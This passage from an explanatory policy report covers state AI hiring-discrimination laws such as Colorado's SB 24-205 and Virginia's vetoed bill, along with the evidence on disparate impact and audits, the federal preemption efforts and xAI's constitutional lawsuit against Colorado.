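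*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argued more generally that law should address harm whatever its cause, and that these bills treated one kind of tool as uniquely suspect. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, urged Youngkin to rely on existing law against "proven and specific harms". Thierer and Melvin, in *R Street Institute Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin*, warned that regulation and legal liability together would crush small developers, and noted that the EU had dropped its own proposed directive on AI liability. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), countered that a "risk-based" bill was not excessive in itself, since industry had consistently asked for such rules.

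Startups raised more practical concerns. The Colorado Technology Association said applicants would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, asked in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* whether his company would be liable if a customer misused a general-purpose model to read résumés. SB 24-205 addressed much of this concern by limiting a developer's duty of care to uses the developer had intended and contracted for, though a small company might have had to pay a lawyer to interpret that limit.

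Governor Polis shared some of these doubts and explained them in a signing statement. He worried about the law's effect on a growing industry and about its "complex compliance regime". He also wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He urged legislators to reconsider that approach before the law took effect.

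### Whether existing civil rights law is enough

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is the best example opponents of new legislation have. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that the software is more likely to turn down applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday says the suit has no merit. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed Mobley's claim of disparate impact by age to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join.

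Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) lists the case among those opening new routes to liability, and Capstone's *Growing Regulatory Risks for AI-Driven Human Capital Management Platforms* calls it a likely bellwether on a question federal courts have not settled. The rulings do establish that, at least in the early stages of a case, a decades-old statute can apply to a software vendor without any new AI law. But Mobley had to infer the software's role from a long run of rejections. The notice provisions of the state bills were meant for people who have no such pattern to point to, such as someone who applies for five jobs and hears nothing.

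Existing law also depends on enforcement. On 23 April 2025, a month after Youngkin's veto, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of job discrimination, began closing cases based only on disparate impact. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) considered it still unclear how the administration's scrutiny would affect employment policy.

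Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal the statute. Applicants can still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to investigate on their behalf. Youngkin and the Chamber said that existing law already covered the problem. That was truer of the statutes than of their enforcement, and the gap between the two has widened since.

### Whether companies should answer for effects they did not intend

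Polis's objection carries less weight in employment, where discrimination law can apply without intent, as Mobley's suit illustrates. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* went further than Polis and said that, under SB 24-205, statistical patterns of inequity would be enough to count as discrimination. But the law's definition covered only *unlawful* impact, so an employer could still defend a screening tool as job-related. EPIC's complaint is more accurate for hiring, because an employer whose tool had an unlawful impact despite reasonable care would have broken Title VII but not the Colorado duty.

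Whether a law should require intent to discriminate remains a question of principle, and Texas, unlike states with Colorado-style bills, chose to require it. Bommasani and colleagues offer the best evidence of what an intent test would miss. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens applicants by how they play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, a model trained on the game results of at least 50 current employees gave every applicant a score. The software did not recommend applicants who scored below 0.5, and employers usually rejected them.

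Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The researchers also examined each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only if a position failed the four-fifths test and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions at once. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 82 (10.6%) had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants. About 5% of positions had an adverse impact on Asian applicants, and those positions received 15% of applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended applicants to the affected positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from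 Asian applicants would have passed.

Nobody appears to have intended these gaps. The games contain no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. There would probably be nothing to examine under a test of intent. A duty to look for disparities might have exposed the gaps, but only if someone checked each position separately.

The study cannot show whether any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs and did not know whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. Defenders of the intent test can fairly argue that some of the gaps may reflect differences relevant to the work. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which the researchers think led them to underestimate the problem. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their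 country, and more than half gave none, so US law may not apply to many of the applications. The results come from one vendor with an unusual method and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

The researchers also found a harm that the state bills barely addressed. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if each decision had been independent. Yet each of the 939 simulated applicants would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. Rejection everywhere is not discrimination under these bills unless it is linked to a protected trait, and a single employer's assessment would not detect it.

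### Whether assessments and notices change anything

Colorado never enforced its assessment requirement, so the closest evidence comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless they have commissioned an independent bias audit within the past year, published a summary, and notified applicants. Researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

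EPIC cites this study as a warning about definitions. The city's law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, or may not use such a tool. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the figures do not show how often employers break the law. They do suggest that a disclosure law achieves little when companies can exempt themselves without telling anyone. The study did not measure whether the few published audits led anyone to change a tool or hire differently.

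Audits can also miss disparities when they pool data. According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and the city's sample calculation appears to merge everything into one set of ratios. An audit of the pymetrics data using that method could have reported the reassuring 0.90 and missed all 82 positions with disparities. The independent audits that Scherer and other critics wanted would not fix this by themselves, because an outside auditor using the same method would get the same result. SB 24-205 also did not specify the level at which companies should look for disparities, although it allowed the attorney general to write more detailed rules.

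### What compliance would have cost

The best-known cost figure comes from Virginia, but its origin is unclear. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, without giving a source. Another article there credited the number to unnamed "industry analysts". Both articles discuss the figure alongside Youngkin's reasons for the veto, but *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) contains no dollar figure.

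The technology industry's estimate was about ten times higher. Adam Kovacevich, head of the industry coalition Chamber of Progress, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that the bill could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, and that each model update would add to this. CIO Dive dates the coalition's analysis to February 2025. The smaller figure may have come from a misplaced decimal point, which would turn $290 million into $29 million, or "nearly $30 million", but none of these articles confirms that.

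Kovacevich valued the state's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so a total cost of $290 million would be 17% of the sector's value, and $30 million would be less than 2%. The articles that quote these two totals do not give the number of companies, the cost to each or the period covered, so readers cannot check either figure. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, which opposed the bill, warned of costs of $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business. The state would have needed three more staff to enforce the bill, at about $425,000 a year.

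The argument about small companies does not depend on these totals, because writing a risk program and an impact assessment takes a larger share of a ten-person startup's budget than of Google's.

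## Whether states may make these rules: Congress, the White House and the courts

Supporters of federal preemption want Congress to set one rule for what they regard as a national market. They argue that if each state defines a covered system differently, as Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia did in their bills, a company that sells one hiring tool in every state must either keep separate paperwork for each state or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Colorado's own leaders raised a similar concern. Within weeks of signing the 2024 law, Polis wrote with Weiser and Rodriguez that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation poses significant challenges" to the technology sector (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

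Opponents of preemption answer that states have long protected consumers while Congress has stalled. They object most to preemption without a federal standard. Federal civil rights law would still apply to a hiring tool, but no federal statute generally requires an employer to tell applicants about the tool or check it for bias.

Most of the bills that would have made up this patchwork failed, though the rules that survived in Texas, Colorado and Connecticut do differ.

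The disagreement crosses party lines. Polis, a Democrat, publicly supported congressional Republicans' attempt to block state AI laws for ten years, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed it, including Weiser, who would have had to enforce Colorado's law. So did 260 state legislators, in a letter led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota.

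### Five federal attempts

The ten-year moratorium was part of the budget bill that the House passed by one vote on 22 May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that treated AI like any other technology. Colorado could not have enforced SB 24-205 until 2035, but it could still have applied its older anti-discrimination act to an employer that used software. Senate Republicans then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it would qualify for a budget bill.

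On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Opposition to preemption was narrower than that margin. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

By November, Republicans were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their leaders considered the annual defense bill but met resistance in both parties and left preemption out of the final version in December. They had not published an agreed text, so nobody can say whether the provision would have overridden a law like Colorado's.

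President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws on the list. Colorado's law was the order's main example. Trump wrote that it might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

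Weiser said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld money from Colorado over the law, although he had called the law "really problematic" that August. The Commerce Department missed its deadline and had not released the list by 29 April, according to Cooper and colleagues.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National AI Legislative Framework, which asked Congress for one set of rules for the whole country. The framework had no legal force, so its effect on Colorado would have depended on how Congress wrote the statute, particularly on whether "AI laws" included rules for employers and landlords who use AI software.

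On 4 June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on the use or deployment of models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

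Most of Colorado's rules would therefore have survived, because notices to applicants, reasons for a rejection and human review all concern the use of a system. It is less clear whether the vendors' duties would have. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Both of Colorado's laws also require vendors to describe their training data, though to customers rather than the public. A vendor could argue that this regulates development, and Colorado could answer that the information is meant to help employers use the tool properly.

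Groups concerned with AI safety objected to the draft anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a maximum. His argument applies mainly to California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models. The draft would replace those laws with federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce, but it would leave states largely free to regulate automated decisions about jobs or housing.

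### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result to leave the patchwork of state rules in place but thinks it could also lead to a federal standard.

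Any such bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to pass something modest. A Democratic Congress now looks unlikely to pass a bare ban on state laws, and Trump would probably veto a federal version of SB 24-205. A compromise like the June draft seems more plausible, but its sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress.

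### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026, while Congress was debating, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver, asking the court to strike down SB 24-205. Polis signed the replacement about five weeks later. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one that the law is too vague and one that it denies people equal protection. The company also quoted doubts that Polis, Weiser and other Colorado Democrats had expressed about the law.

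The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. That may be why the department argued only equal protection. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the department did not mention interstate effects in its complaint, although the administration's main objection for a year had been to the patchwork of state laws.

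### Free speech

xAI argues that building a language model is a form of expression. It chooses training data, writes instructions and tunes the answers of its model, Grok, much as an editor selects articles or a studio designs a video game, and the Supreme Court has protected both activities. A duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination would make xAI change those choices, for instance by reweighting the data.

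xAI says the duty depends on content because it applies to outputs about jobs and loans but not to outputs about protein folding. It says the duty also favors one viewpoint because the law exempts efforts to increase diversity. Laws of that kind must survive "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means to serve it. xAI argues that Colorado cannot meet this test because existing laws already prohibit intentional discrimination.

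Colorado would answer that the law regulates decisions. Rejecting a job applicant is conduct, even if the employer bases the decision on text on a screen. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign and still be a regulation of conduct rather than speech. SB 24-205 also did not regulate what Grok told an ordinary user about race or history, unless somebody used the answer in a consequential decision.

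The law also had a speech clause, under which none of its duties extended to anything that would adversely affect a person's freedom of speech or of the press. The clause gives a judge a reason to read the duties narrowly. It is less useful to a company trying to comply, because it does not specify which duties it limits, and a court would still have to decide whether tuning a model is protected speech.

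The complaint also shows that the terms for the consumer version of Grok already forbid customers to use it for high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs, housing and similar matters, which weakens xAI's account of its burden. Because the duty of care covered only intended uses, xAI had a good argument that it owed no such duty for that version. The duty would have mattered for Grok's business customers, because their terms contain no express ban and xAI says some of them use Grok to help make decisions in health care and legal services.

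The second speech claim concerns the documents that developers had to hand over or publish. xAI says that forcing a company to state facts is still compelled speech. Under the 1985 case *Zauderer*, courts are more lenient when a state requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech. xAI says this rule does not apply because the documents are not advertisements and people disagree deeply about what counts as discrimination. It cites a 2025 decision from the same federal district, *NetChoice v. Weiser*, to support applying strict scrutiny when a state makes companies disclose the risks of their products.

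In xAI's parallel suit against California's AB 2013, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief* argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The trial court refused to block the California law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

That argument fits some of Colorado's duties better than others. A list of the kinds of data used in training is close to a list of ingredients, but a statement of how a developer manages the risk of "algorithmic discrimination" requires the developer to make a judgment in the state's terms. xAI's objection to the second duty is its better speech claim. It is also the claim most likely to outlast the 2024 law, because SB 26-189 still requires vendors to document their tools.

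### Interstate commerce and vagueness

xAI makes a constitutional version of the patchwork argument in its commerce claims. SB 24-205 protected any Colorado resident, with no stated requirement that the resident or the decision be in Colorado. If a clinic in another state used Grok in treating a visitor from Colorado, xAI argues, Colorado would be regulating a contract between two out-of-state companies, and states may not regulate transactions wholly beyond their borders. Even if they may, the company argues, the burden on the national market clearly exceeds any local benefit, because the legislature made no findings that AI systems were discriminating.

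The main obstacle to xAI's argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. xAI accepts this and relies on an exception the Court left open for laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. But xAI says it has business customers and many registered users in Colorado. A judge could also decline to apply the law to the visiting patient without striking down the rules for a Denver employer.

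xAI's vagueness claim is stronger for some terms than for others. Its objection that "reasonable care" is undefined is the weaker one, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for well over a century and SB 24-205 listed steps that would create a presumption that a company had met it. Its objection to "historical discrimination" is stronger. xAI asks how far back a developer must look and which groups count, and the legislature did not say, though the phrase appeared only in an exemption.

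### Equal protection

The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law both required discrimination and permitted it. On the first point, it reasoned that companies had to monitor their systems' results and act on the risk of unequal impact. Because some differences between groups will nearly always appear, a company would adjust its system to shrink them and stay out of trouble, and so would treat people according to race or sex. The department argued that a state that pushes companies into doing this is itself classifying people by race, which the Constitution almost never allows.

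The department's press release says the law required companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact". It omits the word "unlawful", and the best reply depends on that word. In the earlier screening-tool example, the gap in pass rates was not unlawful by itself, because the employer could have defended the tool as job-related. If the gap came from an irrelevant factor, the employer could have removed that factor for everyone. Title VII prohibits closing the gap by adding points to one group's scores or giving that group a lower cut-off.

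The reply does not fully answer the claim. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces a passage in which the department objected that companies had to act before any court had found an impact unlawful. A cautious employer might well remove every gap between groups rather than pay lawyers to defend one. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of its racial results, holding that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable before taking such a step. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law is itself compatible with equal protection. If the department's theory succeeded in full, it would be hard to confine to Colorado, because Title VII puts similar pressure on employers.

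The second claim concerns the exemption for diversity efforts. The department says that by excluding these efforts from the definition of algorithmic discrimination, Colorado allowed companies to discriminate on purpose. xAI adds that a developer could avoid the law's burdens by building a system that favors some races over others.

This interpretation goes further than the exemption's wording. The exemption covered a system used for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It would have covered an employer's use of software to advertise a job more widely, but it did not mention choosing among applicants. A general-purpose model such as Grok is unlikely to have qualified as a whole. The exemption also did not legalize anything that Title VII or Colorado's older discrimination law prohibits.

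The department still has a serious point, because the legislature favored one race-conscious purpose over others and gave no reasons in the statute. A court that agreed could strike down the exemption and leave the other duties in place, which would not give xAI what it wants.

### The pause in enforcement, and where the case stands

No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On 24 April all three parties asked for a pause, since the legislature was about to reconsider the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. Scace's account of a temporary restraining order gives the wrong impression, because Weiser consented to the order and the judge did not assess whether xAI was likely to win.

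In the motion, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the old law or any replacement until he had finished writing the rules. The order goes further and forbids him to investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The order expressly covers any replacement enacted in the 2026 session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

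The company has 28 days after Weiser's department adopts the final rules to make that request. If the department adopts them on 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 29 January, and the ruling could take weeks or months more. SB 26-189 can still take effect on 1 January, but unless the court changes its order, an employer that ignores the new notice rules in January will face no state penalty for it, then or later. Applicants could still sue under older discrimination law.

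Accounts differ on whether the pause covers only xAI. Cooper and colleagues wrote that Weiser had agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, which suggests that other companies could still face enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treated the whole law as paused. The wording on the docket supports the broader reading, because it bars enforcement for "alleged violations" without limiting them to xAI's.

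The replacement law removed the duty of reasonable care, which leaves much of the complaint with nothing to challenge. The Justice Department can no longer argue that this duty pushes companies to adjust their results, and the exemption from it now covers little. EPIC thinks the change may make some or all of the claims moot, meaning the court would have no live dispute to decide. The order allows xAI to file an amended complaint, which could challenge the vendor documents or the law's reach beyond Colorado. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, xAI had filed neither an amended complaint nor its request for an injunction by mid-November, and the only new entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal.

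Courts have refused xAI early relief against two other state AI laws, but neither refusal settles much for Colorado. California's law concerns training data. Minnesota's bans software that creates fake nude images. A judge denied xAI's request in the Minnesota case in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed that ruling too.
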